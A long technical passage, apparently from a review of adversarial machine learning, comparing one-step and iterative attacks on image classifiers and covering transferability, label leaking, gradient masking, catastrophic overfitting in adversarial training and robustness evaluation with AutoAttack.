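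Kurakin and colleagues also recorded how often the correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes, a rough measure of how far past the boundary the images had moved. At a budget of 16, the one-step attack left the correct class in first place for 29.5% of images and in the top five for 57.2%, so it ranked second to fifth for more than a quarter of all images. Under the iterative least-likely-class attack, that share was 3.7%. Twenty steps took images well away from the classes close to their own, where one step typically left them.

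The last column is harder to explain. The untargeted iterative attack has the easier task, yet at a budget of 16 it left accuracy at 25.9%, compared with 0.7% for the targeted one. Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack, on another Inception v3 network, changed the label of all 1,000 photographs with a distortion of a single grey level. The boundaries of such a network can therefore lie very close to the images, and the remaining 25.9% probably reflects a weakness in the search. One possible cause is that the gradient of the untargeted loss vanishes when a network is very confident. But by default Kurakin and colleagues trained with label smoothing, which discourages probabilities close to 1, so this explains the result at most in part. Whatever the cause, aiming at a distant class avoided the problem, so targeting can be worthwhile even for an experimenter who only wants errors.

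### Accuracy curves from 2025 and 2026

Few researchers now measure targeted one-step attacks, so recent comparisons of one-step and iterative attacks mostly record untargeted errors. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) studies attacks on the software that robots use to map their surroundings. It leaves one-step attacks out of its targeted tests on the grounds that a single gradient step is too weak, and uses PGD instead. The success rates of 24% to 62% that Bhagoji and colleagues found make this choice reasonable, although they are well above zero.

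In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) measured the accuracy of a small MNIST network at seven perturbation budgets. Their PGD attack started at a random point and took 20 steps of 0.01.

| Budget | Accuracy after one step | Accuracy after PGD | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 97.7% | 97.6% | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% | 9.5 |
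| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% | 27.7 |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% | 21.9 |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.3 |

The gap between the two attacks depends on the budget. It is 28 percentage points at 0.15 but nearly disappears at 0.02, where almost no image is within reach, and at 0.30, where almost every image is. Comparing the budgets at which the attacks reach the same accuracy avoids this problem. By straight-line interpolation, the one-step attack reduces accuracy to 50% at a budget of about 0.17, and PGD does so at about 0.13. For untargeted attacks on this network, recomputing the gradient reduced the typical distance by roughly a fifth.

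The random start made almost no difference to the totals. With five different seeds, accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.15 stayed between 32.36% and 32.54%.

However, the attack was not at full strength at the largest budget, because its twenty steps of 0.01 add up to only 0.2. A pixel that started 0.3 below its original value could not even get back to it. The effect was negligible here because only 0.4% of images were still classified correctly, but it could be serious with a targeted attack or a more resistant network. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) prevents this by setting the step size to 2.5 times the budget divided by the number of steps, so the steps always add up to 2.5 times the budget. It also measures accuracy on MNIST at intervals of 0.01 up to 0.4, which gives a much finer curve.

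Different networks need separate curves of success rate against budget. A one-step untargeted attack with a budget of 0.2 caused errors on 72% of the images in Hummel and colleagues' test and on about 90% in Wei and colleagues'. On Bhagoji and colleagues' network A, a larger budget of 0.3 caused errors on only 69% of images. A fixed-budget result is useful for comparing two attacks on one network, but the budget needed to reach a boundary on one MNIST network is a poor guide to the budget needed on another.

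Some recent results seem to favour one-step attacks over iterative ones. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) adapted networks pre-trained on ImageNet to smaller datasets and attacked them with distortion budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. On MNIST, their MobileNet's accuracy fell as low as 10.22% under the one-step attack, but only to 69.62% under PGD. They do not report the number or size of the PGD steps.

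If John and Behmanush measured budgets on a scale from 0 to 1, their search must have failed. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image plain grey. A network gives plain grey a single label, so it can be right about at most one class. A complete search would therefore leave accuracy no higher than 11.4% on MNIST, where the largest class has 1,135 of the 10,000 test images, and 10% on CIFAR-10. All six of John and Behmanush's lowest PGD accuracies on these datasets are higher, at 14% to 70%.

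## Experiments that transfer attacks between models

The decision boundary that a white-box attack explores might depend on the images and labels, which other networks share, or on accidents of one training run. Transfer experiments help distinguish these explanations by testing whether adversarial images computed from the gradients of one model, the surrogate, also work against another, the victim.

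Suppose an attack moves an image a distance r along a line that crosses the surrogate's boundary once, at distance a, and the victim's boundary once, at distance b. The example fools the surrogate when r exceeds a, and it transfers when r also exceeds b. The attacker chose the direction without information about the victim, so a transfer suggests that the two boundaries lie close together along it. Longer steps transfer more easily, so their transfer is weaker evidence that the boundaries are close. If a is 1, an example with r = 1.1 transfers only if b is below 1.1, but an example with r = 3 transfers even if b is 2.9.

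A targeted example has to meet a stricter condition, because the victim model must also give the altered image the target label. Two networks could stop classifying a digit as a 7 at the same point and still give it different new labels.

### Two copies of the same network

Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer between models on ImageNet, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Two of their networks, A and B, were Inception v3 models that differed only in their random initial weights and the order of their training examples. The researchers altered 1,000 images using A's gradients and then classified the results with both networks.

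| Attack made on A | Transfer rate to B | Error rate of A | Error rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, untargeted | 56% | 65% | 52% |
| Iterative, untargeted | 46% | 78% | 51% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 13% | 100% | 32% |

The transfer rate covers only the images that A classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and is the share of these that B also got wrong. B's error rate covers all 1,000 images, including the roughly 22% that such a network misclassifies without any attack.

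These definitions explain why the one-step attack leads by ten points in the first column but by only one in the last. Subtracting 22% from A's error rates leaves new errors on about 43% of images after the one-step attack and 56% after the untargeted iterative attack. Multiplying these by the transfer rates gives 24% and 26% of all images, so the two attacks transferred about equally often. The one-step attack has the higher transfer rate because it succeeded on fewer images, probably those closest to a boundary. The same calculation gives only 10% for the least-likely-class attack, so it transfers poorly by either measure.

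The one-step attack still caused the most errors under a stricter count, in which B is wrong only if the correct class is outside its top five. By that count, B's error rate was 28% after the one-step attack, 17% after the untargeted iterative attack and 12% after the least-likely-class attack.

The attacks with transfer rates of 56% and 13% differ in both their goal and their number of steps, so the fall between them, often used as evidence that iteration harms transfer, does not isolate the effect of iteration. The transfer rate falls by 10 points between the two untargeted attacks, which differ only in their number of steps, and by 33 points between the two iterative attacks, which differ only in their goal. Kurakin and colleagues found the same order in all twelve pairings of four networks, which included an Inception v4 and an Inception v3 with a different activation function. Their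 transfer results do not include a one-step least-likely-class attack, which would have completed the comparison. They also count any wrong label from the victim model as a successful transfer, so the 13% does not measure how often the victim predicts the target class.

### Targeted examples that missed their target

A competition at the 2017 NeurIPS conference (then called NIPS) measured how often targeted attacks produced their chosen label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports results for 65 targeted attacks against 107 defences on 5,000 new ImageNet-style images, with maximum pixel changes of 4 to 16 out of 255. The attackers could neither inspect nor query the defences. The best targeted attack produced the chosen label in 40% of its attempts, while the best untargeted attack caused an error in 78%.

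Most of that 40% was probably not transfer in the strict sense. The winning team had seen no transfer of targeted examples in its own tests, so it attacked several widely used public networks. Many entrants probably built their defences on those same networks. Every targeted attack scored zero against at least one defence.

Two other teams also found that targeted attacks transfer poorly. The third-placed team made targeted examples with ten-step attacks on single networks and tested them on many others. The examples lowered the other networks' accuracy but were almost never classified as the target. Sangxia Huang, who came second, fooled a held-out Inception v4 on 92% of images with an untargeted attack on several networks, but found that the targeted version did not transfer well. To help untargeted examples transfer, Huang computed gradients on randomly distorted copies of the image. The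 same technique made the targeted attack much worse, even on the surrogate networks, and the attack typically produced a wrong label other than the target.

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) credits Liu and colleagues with an earlier version of this finding. On ImageNet, their untargeted examples transferred much better than their targeted ones, so they attacked several models at once.

### Momentum and the supposed trade-off

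Kurakin and colleagues had suggested that the better an attack fools its own surrogate, the worse it may transfer. The team that won both attack tracks of the competition weakened that idea. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running total of past gradients to the iterative attack. Their method, MI-FGSM, has this targeted form:

gₙ₊₁ = μgₙ + ∇J(xₙ, t) / ‖∇J(xₙ, t)‖₁

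xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − α · sign(gₙ₊₁)

The total g starts at zero, and the step size α is the budget divided by the number of steps. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm stops a few very large gradients from dominating. With μ = 0 the method is the ordinary iterative attack. With μ = 1, the value that gave the best transfer, g is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far, so a pixel changes direction only when its entry in that sum changes sign.

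Dong and colleagues tested the untargeted form on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all their networks classified correctly, with a budget of 16 out of 255 and ten steps. These are the error rates for examples made on Inception v3:

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Iterative | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
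| Iterative with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Adding momentum to the iterative attack more than doubled its success on the other networks without reducing its success on the surrogate. An attack can therefore be strong on the surrogate and still transfer better than a one-step attack. Even without momentum, the iterative attack transferred better than the one-step attack in two of the twelve pairings of normally trained networks.

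Attacking several surrogates at once also improved transfer. When Dong and colleagues attacked the averaged logits of three other networks, Inception v3 misclassified 46% of the one-step examples, 72% of the iterative ones and 88% of those made with momentum.

The targeted attacks were computed on an average of six networks and tested on a held-out seventh, with the perturbation budget tripled to 48. When the held-out network was one of the four normally trained ones, the one-step attack hit the target for 0.2% to 0.5% of images, the plain iterative attack for 3.3% to 9.0%, and the momentum version for 11.4% to 17.6%. An attack that sent every image to a random wrong class would score about 0.1%. One-step targeted examples therefore transferred worse than iterative ones in this experiment, contrary to the usual claim. The one-step attack reached the target less than 1% of the time even on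 the six networks used to compute it, so it had almost no successes to transfer. When the held-out network was adversarially trained, none of the attacks hit the target on more than 1% of images.

### Targeted hit rates in 2026

In 2017 Dong and colleagues wrote that examples made on only one model could not make an unseen ImageNet network give a chosen label. Such attacks now routinely succeed on undefended networks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares over a hundred attacks, most of them using a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate. It allows an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and up to 300 steps for targeted attacks. The table gives target hit rates for six of the methods. ViT is a vision transformer, so its architecture differs greatly from the convolutional surrogate's.

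| Method | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU: also attacks a random crop of the image | 100% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Logit: raises the target's logit directly | 57.2% | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| CFM: mixes in features of unaltered images | 99.1% | 54.2% | 46.9% | 21.6% | 0.2% |
| M3D: trains a network to generate the change | 88.5% | 89.2% | 59.0% | 32.5% | 0.2% |
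| L2T: learns which image transformations to use | 100% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 0.2% |
| OPS: applies many random transformations and shifts | 84.4% | 19.7% | 27.3% | 13.0% | 45.2% |

Success on the surrogate poorly predicts success in the other columns. SU always reaches the target class on ResNet-50 but rarely does elsewhere, while L2T does well on both. L2T also had the highest average of all the targeted results, although it was developed for untargeted attacks.

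L2T uses only ResNet-50's gradients, yet it can move 80% of images into a region that VGG-16 assigns to the target class. The two networks must therefore have overlapping target regions within 16/255 of most images. The 2017 attacks missed these regions because their searches were poor, so their near-zero hit rates were weak evidence that the networks' boundaries differed.

Defended networks remain much harder to hit. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that all the targeted attacks have limited effect on defences, and most hit rates are below 1% on adversarially trained networks and on networks that clean the image first. The exceptions are L2T, which succeeded with 87% of its examples against one denoising defence, the winner of the 2017 defence track, and OPS, which hit the target on 36% to 70% of images across all five defences. OPS hit the target more often on these defences than on undefended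 VGG-16, which is odd for any attack, and the result needs to be independently repeated before it can count as evidence about defended boundaries.

Transfer rates also depend on the perturbation budget. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a change of 16/255 can damage an image enough to cause errors on many models that share no adversarial direction. They regard targeted transfer as a stricter test, since general damage is unlikely to produce one particular label. When they cut the budget to 4/255, most attacks had targeted hit rates of nearly 0%.

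The results of Wang, Ge and colleagues support this warning about untargeted errors. Their one-step examples, made with ResNet-50's gradients, fooled VGG-16 more often (54.6%) than ResNet-50 itself (49.2%). The adversarially trained network had error rates between 39.7% and 40.6% under the one-step, iterative and momentum attacks. Such similar rates suggest that the network would have made most of these errors on the unaltered images.

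### The gap between two boundaries

Success rates show that the models' boundaries are close to each other, but not how close. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured this distance directly on MNIST. From each test digit, they moved along a fixed line in steps of L2 length 0.05 and recorded where each model's label first changed. The lines pointed towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest digit of another class, or in a random direction.

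Along the adversarial direction, the surrogate network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the average gap between its boundary and a second network's was 0.32. A change of about 1.96 would typically cross both, and the one-step attack in these experiments went well past that, with a length of 5. For most pairs of models, the gap was also smaller than the distance to the boundary in the other two directions, so the similarity was not confined to adversarial examples. However, Tramèr and colleagues counted any change of label as crossing a boundary, so these distances do not show whether the two models assigned the same class beyond it.

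They also estimated how many independent directions lead across the boundary. If the loss is nearly linear, a direction crosses the boundary when its cosine with the gradient is large enough. The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of them can have a cosine of at least α. If the boundary is 1 away along the gradient and the perturbation budget is 5, a direction needs a cosine of at least 0.2, and up to 25 perpendicular directions can meet that threshold. If the boundary is 2 away, the required cosine rises to 0.4 and the maximum falls to 6.

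For two fully connected networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 such directions on the surrogate, of which 24.87 also fooled the victim. Random combinations of the directions, scaled to length 5, fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89%. Adversarial examples for these networks evidently fill large connected regions that overlap. The overlap was much smaller for two convolutional networks, where the surrogate had an average of 15.18 directions, of which 2.24 transferred. All four averages were measured with a large budget and would be lower with a shorter step.

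### Overfitting and its rivals

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative examples may transfer poorly because they overfit, but did not test this. If so, each extra step fits the change to the image more closely to one network's peculiarities, much as a model can overfit its training data. Dong and colleagues describe these peculiarities as small regions around an image where one network gives a wrong label and others do not. When they raised the number of steps from one to ten, the plain iterative attack's success rate on other networks gradually fell, while the momentum version's stayed high. Momentum also made successive changes point in more similar directions, which may have carried the image past such regions.

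Their experiments with several surrogates provide better evidence for overfitting. An exceptional region that three networks share should be rarer than one found in only one network, so the iterative attack should gain most from extra surrogates, and it did. Attacking three networks instead of one raised the iterative attack's success on Inception v3 from between 27% and 38% to 72%, while the one-step attack improved only from about 34% to 46%.

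The length of the change is a simpler explanation. A one-step attack moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, whereas the steps of an iterative attack partly cancel and may leave the image just past the surrogate's boundary. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the budget from 8 to 16, the number of successes on the surrogate rose by less than 1%, but the number that transferred rose by more than 20%. Moving images farther past the surrogate's boundary evidently pushed more of them across the second network's boundary too. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that momentum may help partly by making the change longer in L2. Length cannot explain why momentum beats the one-step attack, though, because one step already moves the pixels as far as the budget allows. Both the direction and the length of the change must therefore matter. Scaling all the changes to the same L2 length before testing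 them on the victim would help separate the two effects.

Neither account explains why some pairs of models share adversarial examples and others do not. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this can depend on which features the models learn. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. Only the quadratic classifier could use this difference, by multiplying the two values. Both classifiers were still easy to fool, but adversarial examples for one no longer fooled the other.

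Recent work on larger models also suggests that transfer depends on what the models have learned. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found weak transfer between networks of the same architecture when only one had been trained to resist attacks, and stronger transfer between resistant networks of different architectures. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports tests on all 3,540 ordered pairs of 60 detectors. Transfer rose when two detectors shared a backbone (the main network inside the detector) or training data, but which factor mattered more depended on the attack. Detectors that largely resisted attacks built on one surrogate model were often vulnerable to attacks built on another, so a single failed transfer is poor evidence that two models' decision boundaries lie far apart.

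## Experiments that train and test models with one-step attacks

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to a network's training images. Classifying these examples correctly should require the network to move its decision boundaries away from the original images. Iterative attacks make adversarial training slow, so researchers first tried it on ImageNet with one-step attacks. The trained networks resisted one-step attacks well, but their decision boundaries had hardly moved.

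In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet in this way. They replaced half the images in each batch with one-step least-likely-class examples, computed from the network's current weights. A fixed budget had produced networks that resisted only that budget, so they drew a new one for each example, between 0 and 16 out of 255. The finished network classified 77.6% of unaltered images correctly, about one point less than a normally trained one. Its accuracy under attack depended on how many gradients the attacker used:

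| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, least likely class | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Iterative, untargeted | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

At a budget of 16/255, adversarial training raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, but under the iterative form of the same attack only from 0.7% to 1.5%. Under the untargeted iterative attack, accuracy was slightly lower with adversarial training than without it. Each successful iterative attack proves that a wrong class lies within the budget, so at least 98.5% of the images had a boundary no more than 16/255 away. Testing the network only with one-step attacks would have suggested that almost none of the correctly classified images had a boundary that close.

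Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on examples from iterative attacks, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suspected that the network would have to be much larger for such training to help.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with untargeted one-step adversarial examples, it classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 87.0% on images attacked with a budget of 16.

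A model trained on one-step adversarial examples can classify them more accurately than clean images, an effect that "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" called label leaking. The untargeted attack computes its step from the correct label, so the step contains information about that label. For example, against a linear classifier with weights w that separates 3s from 7s, the attack adds ε · sign(w) to every image of one digit and subtracts it from every image of the other. A network that learns to tell whether the pattern was added or subtracted can recover the correct label without using the digit's shape.

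A one-step targeted attack on the least likely class avoids the leak because it chooses its target from the network's own output and never uses the correct label. The step therefore adds no information about the label beyond what the network already had. When Kurakin and colleagues used this attack for both training and testing, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% on attacked images at a budget of 16. Random targets worked about as well. Iterative attacks also showed no leak, presumably because their changes are more varied and harder to recognise.

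Label leaking can go unnoticed when the attack causes more errors than it corrects. Kurakin and colleagues retested an MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had adversarially trained in 2014, and found that it leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images at a perturbation budget of 0.3. The attack caused far more errors than that, so the overall accuracy did not reveal the leaking.

### Gradient masking

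Label leaking cannot explain the network that scored 73.9% and 1.5%, since its training examples did not use the correct labels. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found a different cause. A network can have a low loss on one-step examples without moving its boundaries if its loss curves so sharply near each image that the gradient there points in a direction that doesn't help the attack. The one-step attack then makes harmless changes, and the network learns to classify the changed images. This is a form of gradient masking, in which local gradients don't lead attacks to the adversarial examples that remain nearby.

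On a normally trained Inception v3, a one-step least-likely-class attack achieved 19% of the loss that an iterative attack achieved. On Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained network, it achieved 7%. The average gradient was larger on the adversarially trained network (0.17, compared with 0.10), so the loss had not simply become flat around the images.

Transferred examples provide more direct evidence that the adversarially trained network's own gradients were a worse guide to its errors than those of a different network. The network misclassified 26.6% of one-step examples computed from its own gradients, but 36.3% of examples made on an undefended Inception v4. The transferred images were within the same perturbation limit, so an attack with full access to the network could have found them too.

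Tramèr and colleagues then devised a one-step attack that gets round the masking. It first moves every pixel up or down at random by half the budget, then computes one gradient at the new point and spends the other half on a step towards the least likely class. They compared it with an ordinary single step and with two half-sized gradient steps. These are the error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 16/256:

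| Network | One step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, normal training | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, normal training | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, one-step training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 22% of unaltered images. The ordinary one-step attack raised that error rate by fewer than five percentage points, while the attack that began with a random step raised it by nearly 43. On this network, a random first step made the attack more effective than a first step along the gradient did. This was not true of the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, where gradient masking was apparently less severe.

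Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training examples from other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network being trained cannot weaken those examples by distorting its own gradients. For Inception v3, the highest error rate under a range of transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%, and the loss reached by the one-step attack rose from 7% of the iterative attack's loss to between 13% and 18%. But iterative attacks with full access to the network caused about as many errors as before. Ensemble training made the gradients less distorted without moving the boundaries much farther from the images.

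### One-step and iterative training compared

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide residual network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and tested each version with a budget of 8/255. Their iterative training used seven-step PGD.

| Training | Unaltered images | One-step attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| One-step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
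| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

One-step training produced the highest accuracy under a one-step attack, 95.1%, and the lowest under PGD. Mądry and colleagues attribute the 95.1%, which is higher than the accuracy on clean images, to label leaking. After PGD training, accuracy was much more similar under the two kinds of attack, and the network kept 45.8% accuracy under the strongest attack. Iterative training, which had failed on ImageNet, therefore moved decision boundaries on CIFAR-10.

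The one-step-trained network still scored 95.0% when the attack took a random step before the gradient step, but its accuracy fell to 53.7% when Mądry and colleagues attacked it with one-step examples made on a normally trained copy of the network. The random step worked very well at revealing masking on ImageNet, but it missed the masking here, so it is not a reliable test.

### Defensive distillation

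Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, misled attackers for a simpler reason. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant, called the temperature, and then trains a second network at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The second network's logits grow during training to offset the division, so training at a temperature of 100 makes them roughly 100 times their usual size. The defender removes the division when the second network goes into use, but the logits remain large.

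In a distilled network, logits of 4, 2 and 1 would become 400, 200 and 100. With gaps that large, the untargeted gradient would round to zero, and a one-step attack would return the original image. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses differences between logits, which do not vanish. It reached the target for every image on distilled networks, and on MNIST it needed only moderately larger changes than on undistilled networks.

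Dividing a distilled network's logits by a constant restores its gradient. This would not help against the adversarially trained Inception v3, because its gradients were large but pointed in the wrong direction.

### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD training works but needs several gradients for every training image. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that one-step training could do nearly as well if each attack started from a random point inside the budget. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with PGD:

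| Training examples | Unaltered images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step from the image, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| One step from a random point | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| PGD with seven steps | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The one-step runs took about 12 minutes and the PGD run took 4,966 minutes, although much of that difference came from faster training techniques that would also speed up PGD training.

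The early-stopping result shows that one-step training from the image itself worked for a while. The network then lost all its resistance to PGD. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and it usually happens within a single epoch (one pass through the training images).

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded one such collapse in detail. In one-step training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan repeated the training, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that most of the fall took only 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. In a similar run, over the 100 batches around the collapse, accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%, while the cosine similarity between the one-step and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The two attacks now moved the image in unrelated directions.

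Iterative attacks with too few steps also failed to reveal the collapse, so they can be as misleading as one-step attacks. The network's accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while PGD with ten steps defeated it.

During the collapse, images whose correct class had only a small logit lead tended to lose their resistance first. About 16% of the initially resistant images lost it at least 100 batches before the median image did.

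### How the boundary bends along the attack line

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, examined where a collapsed network's boundaries lie. They used one-step attacks of many lengths on a network trained with one-step examples at a budget of 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at some lengths, such as 2/255, but was unexpectedly high at others, such as 6/255. Many images were therefore classified correctly when unperturbed, wrongly after a short step in the attack direction and correctly again after a longer one, so the full-length attack jumped over the region where it would have succeeded.

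Kim, Lee and Lee had described this distortion in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), and traced it to one-step training using only images perturbed by the full budget. The network is not trained on images with smaller perturbations along the way, so it can learn to misclassify them. This is the overshoot described in the theory of one-step attacks, except that the training itself produces the curvature that causes it.

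Mądry and colleagues note that when the perturbation budget is small, the loss is often close enough to linear for one-step attacks and PGD to produce similar examples. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that plain one-step training with a budget of 2/255 gave a CIFAR-10 network 74.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, within two percentage points of the best method in the paper's comparison.

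It is less clear why training allows the collapse. Tramèr and colleagues' account suggests that training leads the network to the distorted solution because it gives a low training loss. Pan's measurements suggest only that the training loss does not prevent the weights from drifting there. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which still resisted PGD, to the collapsed network. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level throughout and was no lower at the end, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its accuracy under PGD.

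*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes that the network loses features that several classes share. The paper's measure of these features fell steeply after a collapse, but the drop could as easily be a result of the collapse as a cause.

### Remedies

Most remedies make the training examples more varied or the loss smoother. N-FGSM (2022) starts from random noise that may exceed the budget, takes one gradient step and does not clip the result. Kim and colleagues' method tests several points along the attack line and trains on the nearest one that the network misclassifies.

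Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, adjusts the length of the step to the curvature. Training already computes a gradient at the start of the step and can obtain another at its end almost for free. SORA divides the slope along the step at its end by the slope at its start to get a ratio v, averages it over recent batches, and limits the next step to

α* = 0.02 / (1 − v), up to a maximum of twice the budget.

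If the slope barely changes, v is close to 1 and the step can reach the maximum length. If the slope halves, v is 0.5 and the limit is 0.04, or about 10/255. The formula comes from treating the loss along the line as a parabola, which peaks where the slope reaches zero. SORA then draws a random length between 0 and α* for each pixel value, so the network cannot adapt to one fixed step.

Until recently, such methods were hard to compare because they were trained with different networks and schedules. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty of them with the same network, ResNet-18, and the same schedule. The table gives the methods' CIFAR-10 accuracies at a budget of 8/255, along with the result of a newer method by Pan.

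| Training method | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no remedy | 42.5% | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 51.5% | 38.3% | 35 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 53.1% | 47.8% | 32 minutes |
| LIET (2025) | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| NuAT (2021) | 54.6% | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
| Pan's method (2026) | 54.6% | 50.5% | 63 minutes |
| PGD training with averaged weights | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

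The first row is not close to zero because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, which is effectively the same as stopping training before the collapse. LIET removes label information during training, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images.

The best one-step methods now match PGD training on this dataset in about half the time or less. After naive one-step training, decision boundaries stay close to the data because the network can distort the gradient. If something prevents that distortion, a single gradient is enough to move the boundaries away.

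Pan's method combines two such output penalties with a safeguard. The method keeps a running average of the weights and tests the network with ten-step PGD after every epoch. If accuracy falls more than eight points below its best value, the average replaces the current weights. Half the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the safeguard, and none of four collapsed with it. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The result can also depend heavily on the threshold. In one run, a threshold of ten points delayed the reset by one epoch, and the network finished with 7.9% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of 50.6%.

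Success on CIFAR-10 also does not reliably carry over to other datasets. On CIFAR-100, NuAT scored 14.4%, while PGD training with averaged weights scored 26.9% and Pan's method 27.2%. Teymourian and colleagues tested several methods on PathMNIST, a collection of small medical images of tissue, and found that accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.9% for N-FGSM and 35.5% for SORA. The gap was much smaller on 100 ImageNet classes, where N-FGSM scored 15.5% and SORA 18.6%. A remedy that prevents the collapse on one dataset may only have made it less likely, so it could still occur on another.

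### Why evaluators try every target

In Pan and Yao's results, increasing PGD from 10 to 50 steps lowered LIET's accuracy only from 56.7% to 56.0%, but AutoAttack lowered it by another six points. For Kim and colleagues' method, accuracy was 13 points lower under AutoAttack than under 50-step PGD. Accuracy under PGD can therefore be far too high as an estimate of robustness, even when adding more steps no longer lowers it.

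AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss and no target.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted difference of logits ratio, once for each of nine target classes.
3. A targeted version of FAB, also with nine targets.
4. Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, using only the network's outputs.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. One of them, Square Attack, needs no gradients, so it provides some protection against gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts that Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest more than 50 defended models and found that many of the published accuracies were over 10 percentage points too high.

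Half of these attacks are targeted, although any wrong label counts as a success. Trying every target, often called a multi-targeted attack, helps because real searches follow local slopes. With a perfect search, it would add nothing to an untargeted attack, because both would succeed exactly when some wrong class can overtake the source class within the budget.

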